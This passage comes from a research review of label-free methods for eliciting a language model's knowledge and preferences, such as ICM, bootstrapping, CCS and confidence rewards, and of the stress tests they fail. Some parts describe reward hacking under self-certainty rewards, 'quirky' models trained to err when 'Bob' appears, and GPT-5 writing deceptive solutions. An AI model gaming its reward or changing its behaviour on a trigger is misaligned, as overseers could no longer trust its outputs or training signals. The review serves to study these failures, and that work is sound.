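Questions of fact needed more than random labels. On GSM8K, random labels raised accuracy by about 10 points but never above roughly 61%, while gold labels raised it to about 68%. Random labels therefore closed around 60% of the gap between using no examples and using examples with gold labels. The table shows the share of this gap that two methods closed across the team's datasets, for both prompting and fine-tuning.

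| Labels | Share of gap closed by prompting | Share of gap closed by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random few-shot | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with contradictions removed | 83–100% | 91–99% |

Shrivastava and colleagues had the model label 512 examples, fine-tuned it on them, and used the updated model to label the next 512. On Alpaca and GSM8K, but not on TruthfulQA, this bootstrapping was unnecessary because zero-shot predictions with contradictions removed were almost as good for fine-tuning as gold labels.

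These results make Wen and colleagues' perturbed-label control harder to interpret. If random labels work about as well as gold ones in an Alpaca prompt, it is surprising that random errors did so much damage. The stray space at the end of their prompts may partly explain this, because removing it helped prompts with random labels more than prompts with no examples. Random errors may therefore do less harm than the original control suggested, though nobody seems to have rerun it with the corrected prompt.

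These results also weaken one argument that the model hadn't seen the benchmark's answers in pretraining. Wen and colleagues pointed out that Llama's zero-shot accuracy on Alpaca was about 50%, which seems low for a model that had memorised the labels. But if one random example can raise accuracy so much, a low zero-shot score may only show that the prompt was confusing. Galatolo and Beloucif have better evidence, from a different dataset. They trained a probe on Llama 2, which came out in July 2023, using preference data released that November. The probe reached 78.3% accuracy, so preference information in base models doesn't depend on leaked labels.

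### More labels

The original Alpaca and GSM8K experiments used only a small part of the available data. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on gold labels improved by around 10 percentage points. The label-free methods mostly didn't improve, and any gains were smaller. Some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Labelling everything once and keeping those labels fixed prevented the collapse, but extra data still didn't help.

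The team's explanation is that larger training runs probably teach the model something new, while small ones mostly bring out what it already knows. For preferences, 30,000 human labels could convey the raters' particular tastes, including any liking for long answers. They would also average out more of the noise in individual verdicts, which would help even if the model had little left to learn about helpfulness.

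This complicates the cost argument for ICM. Wen and colleagues expect further gains from label-free training because unlabelled data is practically unlimited, and their results did improve between 512 and 5,000 comparisons. But the simpler methods stopped improving somewhere below 30,000 comparisons. Shrivastava and colleagues think ICM might also fall behind gold labels at 30,000, although they didn't test it.

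### An attempt to reproduce ICM

They also tried to run ICM on Alpaca, using the published code and settings that the original authors confirmed. Label accuracy rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the search had finished labelling a batch of 256 examples. With so few examples, 46% is hard to distinguish from guessing. When the task was to identify bloggers' gender, accuracy rose to about 65%, then drifted down to about 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

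The researchers could have stopped the search at its 75% peak, but only because they had the correct labels to measure accuracy against. A user without labels would see only a growing set of verdicts and a coherence score. That score can't be relied on to fall when accuracy does, because the search is designed to raise it. A sample of human labels would reveal the peak, but the method would then no longer be label-free. Shrivastava and colleagues considered it unfair to report the accuracy from an early stop, especially because the labels were good for only a short part of the run.

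The failure doesn't show that the original results were wrong. Wen and colleagues were suspicious of them too, so they repeated the experiment on different datasets and on a copy of the data with the labels removed, and one co-author replicated the findings on Claude 3.5 Haiku with separate code. Other teams have also obtained useful labels from ICM, including the team that built the moral reward model in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026). But ICM sometimes collapses without warning, which is risky in the situation it was designed for, where nobody can check the labels.

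Shrivastava and colleagues caution that they couldn't reproduce ICM and so took its scores from the original paper, where the stray space may have lowered them. They also note that bootstrapping may optimise mutual predictability indirectly, since each new label depends on earlier ones. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, go further and treat bootstrapping and ICM as special cases of the same procedure. On that view, the simple methods do what ICM does with less computation, and their success isn't evidence against coherence.

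The other caution is that every method in the comparison was tested with training sets that were roughly balanced, in which no other feature was more salient than the correct answer and each example had a label the team could treat as objectively right. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect the simple techniques to elicit superhuman knowledge from a very capable model, for instance where a mistaken human belief is both consistent and salient.

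### How easy are preferences to elicit?

The results still show that a base model can reproduce raters' preferences on data like Alpaca with very little help. This supports the assumption that models learn a usable concept of helpfulness in pretraining, at least if agreement with raters is the measure. It doesn't show that the ICM search is needed to elicit that concept. On Alpaca, a new label-free method should first have to beat a prompt with one randomly labelled example.

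Other preference data can be much harder to label. Galatolo and Beloucif had assistant models label three datasets using a written rubric. Qwen 3 14B, the largest model they tested, matched 89.9% of the existing labels on Nectar and 71.2% on UltraFeedback. On HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness, it matched 47.2%, and none of the smaller models did meaningfully better than chance.

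Part of the problem is that people agree on only about 63% of HH-RLHF comparisons. Yet a probe trained on 500 labelled examples reached 57–62%, so the models' activations contained information that was missing from their answers. Galatolo and Beloucif used assistant models with a rubric, not base models with in-context examples, so ICM or bootstrapping might do better. The criteria for the two datasets are much the same, that a response be helpful and harmless, so success on Alpaca isn't evidence that a model will recover raters' preferences wherever the instructions use those words.

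## Why should a coherent set of labels be an accurate one?

Qiu and colleagues suggest how the ICM search can produce accurate labels without checking any. A pretrained model gives high probability to sets of answers that resemble its training data, so the most probable set should be accurate if the right answers also resemble that data. They prove a version of this for cases where some correct labels are available. For preferences, the main doubt is whether the right answers resemble the data.

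### Coherence and description length

Take a list of questions and choose one answer to each. For comparisons, this is just a labelling. Its coherence is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all the answers together, which one can work out an answer at a time:

coherence = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

Here a₁ is the answer to the first question, and the bar means "given". The order of the questions shouldn't matter, so the theory requires the model to obey a chain rule:

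P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁) = P(a₂) × P(a₁ | a₂)

Exact Bayesian reasoning follows this rule, but language models follow it only approximately because their predictions depend on the order of the examples in a prompt. The size of the error is an open question.

Coherence can also be measured as description length. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a message with probability p, so a labelling with a joint probability of 1/8 takes three bits. The most coherent labelling therefore has the shortest description in a code built from the model's own probabilities, though it need not be simple in any other sense.

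The most coherent set of answers can include some that aren't the most likely on their own. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries, at 35% each, but only 17.5% of people use mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Mayonnaise on both is therefore the most coherent pair of answers. Choosing answers for coherence can likewise correct one that looks likely alone but fits badly with the rest.

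### Two concepts that could explain the labels

Suppose a model has two ideas of what the labels in a set of comparisons might mean, "more useful" and "longer". Before seeing any labels, it gives "longer" a probability of 60% and "more useful" 40%. Each label follows the chosen concept 90% of the time. There are ten comparisons, and in six of them the more useful response is also the longer one. In the other four, as with the meal-delivery plan, the more useful response is shorter. (All these numbers are invented.)

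The joint probability of always choosing the more useful response is

0.4 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.6 × 0.9⁶ × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.140

The second part is tiny because it covers the possibility that the concept was "longer" and four labels broke the pattern by chance.

| Labelling | Joint probability | Description length | Labels that match usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the longer response | 0.209 | 2.26 bits | 6 of 10 |
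| Always the more useful response | 0.140 | 2.84 bits | 10 of 10 |
| Longer in two of the four disputed pairs, more useful in the other two | 0.004 | 7.86 bits | 8 of 10 |

A search for the most coherent labelling would settle on one that prefers the longer response every time, even if the researcher wanted usefulness. The mixed labelling, which sometimes prefers the shorter response, is more accurate by that standard but much less coherent.

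The top two labellings differ by 0.58 bits, which is log₂(0.6/0.4). This difference comes from the prior (the model's starting probabilities) and would be about the same with a thousand comparisons, so more unlabelled data wouldn't help.

A little outside information could reverse the result. If a trusted person chose the more useful response in one pair where the concepts disagree, the odds would go from 3 to 2 in favour of "longer" to 6 to 1 in favour of "more useful". A trusted label on a pair where the concepts agree would not change the odds. A prompt that named usefulness could also reverse the result if it raised that concept's probability above 50%.

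### What Theorem 5.5 establishes

The main theorem applies when someone has N correct labels for randomly chosen questions. A labelling could match all of them and still be wrong elsewhere, so Qiu and colleagues subtract a penalty for long descriptions:

score = accuracy on the N known labels − √[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

L is the description length in bits, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With 100 known labels and a δ of 5%, the penalty is 0.36 for a 10-bit labelling and 0.73 for a 50-bit one. A 50-bit labelling that matched every known label would score 0.27, less than a 10-bit labelling that matched only 70% of them.

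L depends on the choice of prior, and Theorem 5.5 concerns which prior is best. It treats the right answers as a random draw from some data-generating process. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out small terms, the accuracy of the winning labelling is at least

A − √[2 log₂(1/δ) / N] − √[2 / (N log₂(1/δ))] × (H + KL)

A is the average accuracy of labellings drawn from the process, and H (entropy) measures how varied they are. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prior is from the process. It is the only part that depends on the prior, so the guarantee is strongest when the prior matches the process as closely as possible. (The printed theorem has the opposite sign in front of H, but the proof implies this one, and the best prior is the same either way.)

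Qiu and colleagues add that a pretrained model is the best available prior because it has learned from the largest sample. This claim is plausible, but it isn't part of the proof.

The guarantee is also weak for realistic amounts of data. The proof assumes that log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the description length. If the description takes 50 bits and "much larger" means ten times, the bound doesn't guarantee better-than-chance accuracy on two-way comparisons with fewer than 4,000 correct labels. Qiu and colleagues caution that the method with the best lower bound may not be the best in practice, and they haven't compared coherence directly with other ways to prevent overfitting.

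### What is missing when there are no labels

ICM has no known labels. With N at zero, the penalty is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. Conjecture 5.9 is an attempt to fill this gap, and it starts from a consequence of the chain rule:

log P(new | old) + log P(old) = log P(new) + log P(old | new)

The "old" examples are those the model learned from, and the "new" ones are the labels the search has to choose. Because the old examples are fixed, making the new labels predictable from them is the same as looking for new labels that are short to describe and help predict the old examples. In effect, the training data takes the place of the known labels.

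The conjecture is that maximising coherence alone gives the same result as the penalised score in the long run, if the number of unlabelled questions is right. The argument assumes that total training loss rises roughly in line with the number of errors, and that per-question averages stabilise as questions are added. Qiu and colleagues prove neither assumption in general. They also warn that questions on a narrow topic can easily outnumber the relevant training examples, and that the harm to accuracy then has no limit.

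They reply to the worry that a search for coherence will find a consistent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. They require the right labelling to have a shorter description than the average labelling drawn from the prior. But this isn't enough if the search returns only the most coherent labelling. In the two-concept example, the "useful" labelling takes 2.84 bits, well below the prior's average of about 5.6, but the search still returns the "longer" labelling instead.

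### ICM's score and Gibbs sampling

Mutual predictability scores each label given all the others, not just the earlier ones, so ICM doesn't maximise the joint probability. In the two-concept example, the score is −1.525 bits for the longer labelling and −1.531 for the useful one, a gap of 0.006 bits compared with 0.58 under the joint probability. Once nine labels in the prompt have shown which concept is in use, that concept's initial probability hardly matters.

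ICM's score is therefore nearly the same for two equally coherent concepts. As with reversed labels, the choice between them probably has to happen early in the search. Qiu and colleagues expect the two scores to favour similar labellings when the prompt is already so long that further examples add no information. That holds here after a few labels, but the small remaining difference between the scores determines the choice between usefulness and length.

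They propose Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical technique, to maximise coherence itself:

1. Start with any set of answers.
2. Choose one question at random.
3. Draw a new answer to it from the model's probabilities, given all the other current answers.
4. Repeat from step 2.

The procedure doesn't need to calculate the coherence of the whole set. In the long run, it visits each set in proportion to 2^(β × coherence), where β controls how strongly it favours coherent sets. With β at 1, it would visit the longer labelling 1.5 times as often as the useful one, and with β at 10, nearly 60 times as often. But reaching these proportions may take a very long time, because the sampler has to pass through improbable mixed labellings to get from one concept to the other, and a high β makes them even less probable.

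Gibbs sampling also works on open-ended questions because the model writes a new answer at each step. ICM would have too many possible answers to score on these questions. Debate between two copies of a model is Gibbs sampling with two questions, and bootstrapping approximates Gibbs sampling when β is close to 1.

### The experiments

Qiu and colleagues describe their experiments as preliminary. In the main experiment, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct answered sets of 100 GSM8K math questions over 40 rounds of a faster version of Gibbs sampling, which redraws many answers at once. With the best setting, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. In a separate run, accuracy on 200 questions outside the sampled set rose from about 30% to 38–40%. The model's published score on this benchmark is 44.4%, so the procedure may mostly have recovered an ability that the initial prompt did not bring out.

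The average run peaked at 45.9% near round 20, but finding the peak requires an answer key. Some early trials collapsed onto coherent but inaccurate answers. To prevent this, the team drew half of the new answers using only the starting context.

Another experiment used a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to compare honest solutions by GPT-5 with solutions GPT-5 had written to be wrong but convincing. When the small model scored each solution separately, it gave the deceptive ones higher probability. But related honest solutions helped it predict one another more than related deceptive ones did. GPT-5 wrote the deceptive solutions on request, so the result may not apply to deception that arises in training.

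The team also tested different priors by checking whether chatbots with more coherent answers had higher ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote between chatbots' replies. As the prior model got larger, the relationship improved most for base models, less for reasoning models and least for chat models. The ratings record which replies voters liked, although the team treats them as a measure of truthfulness. The result is better read as weak evidence, from eight chatbots, that coherence, as measured by a base model, tracks popularity.

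The most worrying result for preferences came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered twelve scientific questions and four emotional ones over 2,048 rounds. Its scientific answers drifted towards the style of the emotional ones, until it was describing photosynthesis as a "sacred invitation". The answers had become more alike but presumably less useful for learning biology. The team chose this example partly because the effect was clear, and two other setups showed it less consistently.

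### What process produced the data?

In Theorem 5.5, an answer is accurate if it matches one drawn from the data-generating process. For arithmetic, this is nearly the same as being correct, because most people who write down a sum try to get it right and readers can check it. For the question "Which response is better?", the process is everything that led people to praise some writing and criticise other writing. Those people may have been well informed, but they may also have been polite, in a hurry or trying to sell something.

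An informed preference, such as the meal-delivery founder's verdict after working out the delivery costs, is a different target. Some writing records such verdicts, for example when people look back on advice they once resented, but first reactions are probably much more common. A prior that matches human writing very closely will reproduce that balance. A better approximation to the data could therefore strengthen the theorem's guarantee while making the labels a worse guide to what the founder would want.

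Qiu and colleagues suggest that one can change the target by changing the prior, for instance to a model of what people find easy to read or one trained on human preferences. This may work, but it brings back the human judgments that a label-free method is meant to avoid. They also warn that a small mismatch between the prior and the intended values can have an arbitrarily large effect under strong optimisation, even if it barely affects accuracy.

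### Rewards for confidence

A related group of methods rewards a model for being confident in its own output. Low entropy and self-certainty are the usual measures. Both look at how the model spreads probability over the next token, and average the result over a response:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

self-certainty = average over the vocabulary of log₂[(1/V) / p]

V is the number of possible next tokens. With only two, an even split has an entropy of 1 bit and a self-certainty of 0. A 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.47 bits and a self-certainty of 0.74.

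Confidence rewards score each response separately, so a model can earn high rewards for two answers that contradict each other. A coherence score would penalise the contradiction. Training on confidence rewards also changes the model whose confidence they measure, so the reward can rise without the answers improving. The original ICM search leaves its model unchanged.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced Intuitor, which uses self-certainty as the only reward, and reported that it did as well on mathematics as training with correct answers. Later work found that such gains often don't last. In *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), most base models improved for about 20 training steps and then declined, while models that had already been through assistant training gained little. Much of the early improvement came from following the answer format. Words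 such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in reasoning, became rarer as training went on.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the pattern as sharpening. If the reward goes to whichever answer a model gives most often, and each round doubles that answer's odds, a leading answer with a 40% share will rise to 57%, then 73%, then 84%, whether or not it is right. When the team trained a model on 25 math problems one at a time, using an entropy reward, the model's answer switched between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its original answer.

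The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) says that entropy rewards are informative only when the model already gives good solutions a useful share of probability and its confidence tracks correctness on the task. He et al. found that majority-vote rewards were stable when models trained on 128 problems or fewer, but that models learned to exploit the reward with 512 or more. They suggest that training on a small set of problems changes the model too little to do general damage.

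Training a model on its own certainty can severely reduce its accuracy. In *PRISM*, Ghimire, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on self-certainty for six passes through a math dataset, and its GSM8K accuracy fell from 68.6% to 1.1%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on different problems also got worse on GSM8K but improved on two other math tests. During the smaller model's training, the rewards had almost no correlation with accuracy, so they could not be used to decide when to stop.

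More selective rewards reduce the problem. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports two models whose self-certainty kept rising while their accuracy on a validation set fell to zero. The paper's alternative compares responses at several points, from the most to the least certain parts of each, and rewards a response only if it beats at least three-quarters of the others in these comparisons. On Qwen3-1.7B, average accuracy across 12 benchmarks rose from 39.2% to 45.3% by the end of training, compared with 43.5% for Intuitor at its best checkpoint.

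All of these tests used questions with right answers. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, tried a confidence reward on open-ended writing, which is closer to a preference task. They fine-tuned a model on good writing, then rewarded it for text to which this fine-tuned model assigned high probability. Scores rose from 83.1 to 84.5 on one long-form writing benchmark but fell from 85.8 to 84.7 on creative continuation. The writing also became more formulaic, because always choosing the most predictable next word is the surest way to earn the reward. For the meal-delivery plan, such a reward might well produce some praise and a few stock suggestions.

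The correction gives extra reward to words that the fine-tuning on good writing had made more likely, especially words that are still not obvious choices. This raised the two scores to 86.3 and 86.4. Other language models did the grading, so the gains may partly reflect what those models tend to rate highly. The method also depends on a collection of writing that somebody had already judged to be good.

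## What do the methods find when another feature is more salient than the intended one?

The methods often find the more salient feature instead. Salience is how readily a model picks up a feature as the one that organises a set of examples, and a consistency rule does not make the intended feature the most salient. Naming the intended feature in the prompt only sometimes helps. Researchers showed this for CCS in 2023 and found similar problems in 2026 in a prompting method closely related to ICM.

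### Any yes-or-no feature can satisfy CCS

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, began with a short proof. Take any feature h that assigns each question a 0 or a 1, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Then imagine a probe that gives the "Yes" half of each pair the score h and the "No" half the score 1 − h. Both terms of the CCS loss, which rewards opposite and confident scores, are zero:

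consistency term = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence term = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The confidence term is zero because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe's final answer, the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, is h. A probe whose answer depends only on the number of letters can therefore achieve the lowest possible loss.

For a preference, h could be whether the first response is longer. The probe would then confidently choose the long, flattering response B for the meal-delivery plan, whichever response came first. Like the count of labellings that asymmetry allows, this example shows that the rule excludes almost nothing of interest.

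A second theorem starts from any trained probe and constructs another with the same loss that gives whatever answers one likes. (It uses a version of the loss that treats scores near 0 and near 1 alike.)

These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A CCS probe is a single direction in the model's activations, so it can only detect features that the activations represent linearly. Training could still usually find truth. The proof shows only that the loss gives no reason to expect this, so experiments have to settle the question.

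### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested three models, and their main results come from Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. They trained CCS from 50 random starting points in each setting. They also tried two methods with no consistency term. One uses the top principal component, and the other uses k-means to sort the differences between the halves of each pair into two clusters.

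In the first experiment, half the film-review prompts, chosen at random, ended with the word "Banana" and the rest with "Shed". The methods had previously done well at telling positive reviews from negative ones, but their accuracy fell to about 50%. The principal component and k-means separated the prompts by the added word instead. CCS gave mixed results, but many of its 50 probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

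Examples in real datasets are unlikely to end in the words "banana" or "shed", so the next experiment inserted an opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and said that she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. All three methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough for Chinchilla and T5. It had too little effect on an instruction-trained version of T5, so the team gave that model five sentences of her opinion.

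This experiment counts less against the methods than the first, because a reader who believed the description of Alice might reasonably follow her too. The team also notes that the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matched the one earlier in it, without representing her opinion.

In the third experiment, the prompt only implied an opinion. The task was to choose the topic of a short text, and the prompt included examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, refused to say "company" even when that was the right answer. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given. Those probes still did well on other topics, so they had not failed generally. The principal component and k-means mostly still gave the right answer.

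Finally, the team changed only the instructions on TruthfulQA. Accuracy was poor with a plain prompt but improved when the prompt asked for literal, carefully researched answers, whether or not it attributed them to a "Professor Smith". A researcher without labels would have no principled way to choose between these prompts.

A probe trained on labels worked well throughout these experiments, so the information was still in the activations. Something else was just more prominent.

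### How the results have held up

The effect of "Banana" is odd, since the word appears in both halves of a pair and should cancel out when a probe compares them. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that models also represent combinations of features, such as a positive label together with the word "Banana". Suppose the "positive" half exceeds the "negative" half along one direction by 5 in banana pairs and by 1 in shed pairs. The usual normalisation subtracts the average gap of 3. That leaves +2 for every banana pair and −2 for every shed pair, which CCS can use as a perfectly consistent feature.

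Their remedy, cluster normalisation, has three steps:

1. Average the activations of the two halves of each pair. This should cancel out anything on which the halves differ, including which one is true.
2. Group pairs with similar averages, using a standard clustering algorithm.
3. Normalise the "positive" and "negative" halves separately within each group.

In the example, this would subtract 5 from the gap in the banana group and 1 from the gap in the shed group, leaving zero in both. The table shows accuracy on film reviews with Mistral-7B.

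| Distraction | CCS | CCS with clusters | Principal component | Principal component with clusters | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |

These results confirm the basic problem, but Laurito and colleagues generally found weaker effects than the original team had. On Mistral-7B, Alice's stated opinion pushed most CCS probes' accuracy towards chance, but only a few seemed to track her opinion. Laurito and colleagues couldn't replicate the implied-opinion experiment on any of the three models they tried.

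Cluster normalisation didn't help when the instructions changed. On a set of true and false claims, CCS scored 66% with a plain prompt and 76% with the professor prompt, and cluster normalisation changed neither score by more than one percentage point. A probe trained on labels scored 81% with both prompts.

The method could also make preference judgments worse. If the longer response is more useful in 80% of pairs, and the algorithm groups pairs by whether the longer response comes first, then 80% of the correct answers within each group would be the same. Normalising would therefore remove part of the signal for usefulness along with the signal for length. Randomising the order of responses balances the correct answers across the whole dataset, but not within these groups.

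It is hard to predict how much such an imbalance would matter. Like CCS, the principal component got worse when Canavan and colleagues trained it only on correct math solutions, but not when they trained it only on incorrect ones.

Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to make mistakes whenever "Bob" appears in the prompt. Probes trained on easy questions in truthful contexts rarely switched to Bob's answers when tested on his prompts. On Bob's hard questions, CCS trained this way recovered 54% of the gap between an untruthful probe and a truthful one, but it recovered only 15% when trained on all the data, including Bob's prompts. So CCS did much better when somebody had first picked out examples to trust, which is a form of supervision.

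Prompt wording affected these results too. With Mistral 7B, CCS recovered 67% of the gap when every question used the same template, but none of it when the templates varied. When each varied prompt ended with the same question about factual correctness, CCS recovered 52%.

### Other people's beliefs are consistent too

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that adding more consistency rules would exclude the wrong features, because a capable model must represent other people's beliefs to predict what they write. Those beliefs are mostly consistent, so a feature that tracks them would also satisfy the new rules. Burns has suggested that there may be only a few such features, in which case researchers could list them and find the model's own view among them. Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many, because it would help a model to represent superstitions and the beliefs of different political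 groups, cultures and famous people.

For questions of fact, researchers can at least try to define the model's own view. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a "default belief" as what a model consistently says in its ordinary assistant persona when it has no incentive to lie. The study tests whether eight existing probes recover this belief while the model plays a character who believes the opposite. It keeps only questions that the assistant usually answers correctly.

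This definition is hard to apply to preferences. A base model has no ordinary assistant persona, and an assistant's default judgment between two responses partly reflects the human ratings used in its training. Preference questions also have no objective answers to filter them by. A bank lender, a first-time founder and a paid rater could each have a consistent view of the meal-delivery plan, and a model could represent all three. It isn't clear that the model has a further view that deserves to be called its own.

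### A private taste for the sun

Wen and colleagues argue that mutual predictability answers this criticism of CCS. It rules out labellings with no recognisable pattern, but a labelling in which the banana prompt always won would still be easy to predict.

Wen and colleagues show a different limit with their own failure case, in which a person privately prefers poems that mention the sun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and the prompt had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judge only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. Wen and colleagues explain that the concept isn't salient to the model, whose idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

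No improvement to the search could fix this. Suppose a second person always prefers the poem *without* the sun. The poems, the prompt, the model and the consistency rules are the same for both people, so a label-free method will produce the same labels for both. If those labels match the first person's taste 70% of the time, they match the second's 30% of the time, and the average is 50% whatever labels the method produces.

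This argument applies to any taste that is as likely as its opposite, given the information available to the method. Label-free methods can do better than chance on common tastes because the training text makes some preferences more likely than others. For example, most people who comment on a recipe want it to work.

To recover an unusual taste, a method needs information about the person, such as a sentence in the prompt, some of their past choices or a few labels. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so picking out one taste from 1,000 equally likely ones takes at least log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 choices. In practice it would take more, because people are inconsistent and many pairs don't distinguish between the candidate tastes.

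The founder who knows the business will lose money but wants to run it as a gift to an isolated town is in the same position as the person who likes sun poems. If the prompt contains only the business plan, no method can distinguish this founder from one who expects a profit.

In most of the other failures in this section, by contrast, the model has the intended concept and the prompt names it, but the method picks up something else.

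### The 2026 stress tests

Canavan and colleagues wanted more realistic distractions than bananas and sheds. They tested CCS, the principal component, and several ways of prompting a base model, mostly with Llama 3.1 8B. They used bootstrapping, which takes less compute, as a substitute for ICM, and didn't test any methods that fine-tune the model.

One test has almost the same format as a preference comparison. The prompt contains a GSM8K problem, a correct solution, an incorrect solution, and the claim that the first is more correct than the second. The team then added a distraction that had nothing to do with which solution was right:

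| Distraction | Typical effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user mentions that a professor gave one of the two answers | Fell by more than 10 points |
| One solution has extra or altered punctuation | Changed by less than 5 points |
| One solution is in the past or future tense | Changed by less than 2 points |

Since the professor was right half the time, a method that always followed the professor would score 50%. In an invented example, a method whose accuracy fell from 80% to 68% could be following the professor on about 40% of the problems and working normally on the rest. So the professor's opinion substantially influenced the methods' answers but did not fully determine them, whereas Alice's did in the earlier experiments. Cluster normalisation didn't help here.

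The next test used statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, each labeled for factual correctness and political leaning, with no correlation between the two labels. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones. With a prompt about whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers still matched the political labels better.

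Political claims are hard to check from memory, so a small model's low accuracy on the facts isn't surprising. But this difficulty doesn't explain why the answers followed politics instead. It also seems a poor explanation for the results on comments from news sites. The prompt there asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, which is usually easy to recognise, but most methods' answers matched the toxicity labels at least as well as the explicitness labels.

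Bootstrapping was the only method that worked on the news comments, but it failed on the political statements. This suggests that a prompting method can sometimes use the name of the intended concept when a probe can't, which is mildly encouraging for ICM because it also relies on the wording of the prompt.

### Confidence about questions with no agreed answer

In the test most relevant to preferences, the team mixed solutions to GSM8K problems with normative political claims, such as the claim that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones, and middling scores to the political claims. The team used the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

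They measured how much of the overall spread in scores comes from the math problems:

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

Var(X) = ½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²

G is the set of scores on GSM8K, P is the set of scores on the political claims, and X is an equal mixture of the two. Var is the variance, and μ_G and μ_P are the average scores. These invented examples show how the measure behaves when the math scores are all +2 or −2:

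| Scores on political claims | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| +0.5 or −0.5 | 94% |
| +2 or −2 | 50% |
| 3.5 or 4.5 | 33% |

In the first row, the method gives decisive judgments on the math and nearly neutral ones on the politics, as it should. In the second, its judgments are equally decisive on both. In the third, it has mainly learned to distinguish political claims from math problems.

Every label-free method scored below 60%, including some that distinguished correct from incorrect math solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct solution gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance.) Their accuracy on math did not make their judgments cautious on questions without agreed answers.

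But a low figure doesn't always mean overconfidence. CCS mostly separated the two datasets, as in the third row, partly because their material was so different. Bootstrapping was good at the math but overconfident about the politics. A shorter account, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), adds that bootstrapping ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct.

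A probe trained with labels did much better when the team gave it a target of 0.5 for the political claims. The model can therefore represent the difference between questions that have a right answer and questions that don't, but somebody has to label the ones that don't.

A preference dataset contains both kinds of question. In some pairs, one response misses a fatal flaw in a business plan, while in others both responses find the flaw and differ only in tone. These results suggest that a method's confidence may not distinguish the two kinds of pair, which would limit the benefit of training a reward model only on the labels in which the method is confident.

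### Ensembles and easy questions

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was an ensemble of up to 256 probes, either random directions or principal components, in the hope that some of them track the intended feature. In one version, each probe in turn labels the training data and gets a weight of +1 if it agrees with the ensemble built so far on more than half of the examples, and −1 otherwise.

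The second remedy was to add an easy task with known answers, consisting of statements about which of two numbers is larger. The team trained one probe on a combination of the CCS loss and a supervised loss on the easy task. They also weighted the probes in an ensemble by their AUROC on the easy task, with weights proportional to e^(AUROC/0.1). A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 would get about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5.

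Both remedies helped sometimes, but not reliably. Only ensembles of principal components followed factual correctness over political leaning on the PolitiFact statements, but these ensembles still followed toxicity on the news comments.

Voting might fail for preferences, as in the business plan example. Response B is longer, more flattering and closer to what the user hopes to hear, while response A is more useful. If an ensemble had one equally weighted probe for each of these four features, B would win by three votes to one. Salient features often occur together in real responses, so agreement among their probes is weak evidence of quality.

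Easy questions look more promising, but they have to be relevant to the intended feature. A probe for flattery should do no better than chance on statements about numbers, so it would get little weight, but the same might be true of a probe for usefulness. Easy comparisons would be closer to the task, especially ones where usefulness conflicts with another feature, such as a short correct answer against a long wrong one. Someone would still have to decide which comparisons are easy and whose standard to use.

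### Rivals to usefulness, and failures nobody would notice

The evidence that B's other appealing features would distract a label-free method is strongest for agreement with the user. The professor experiment tested something similar, although the opinion there belonged to someone the user cited. In their shorter account, Canavan and colleagues attribute poor results on another of their datasets to answer length, among other features. None of these tests covered flattery.

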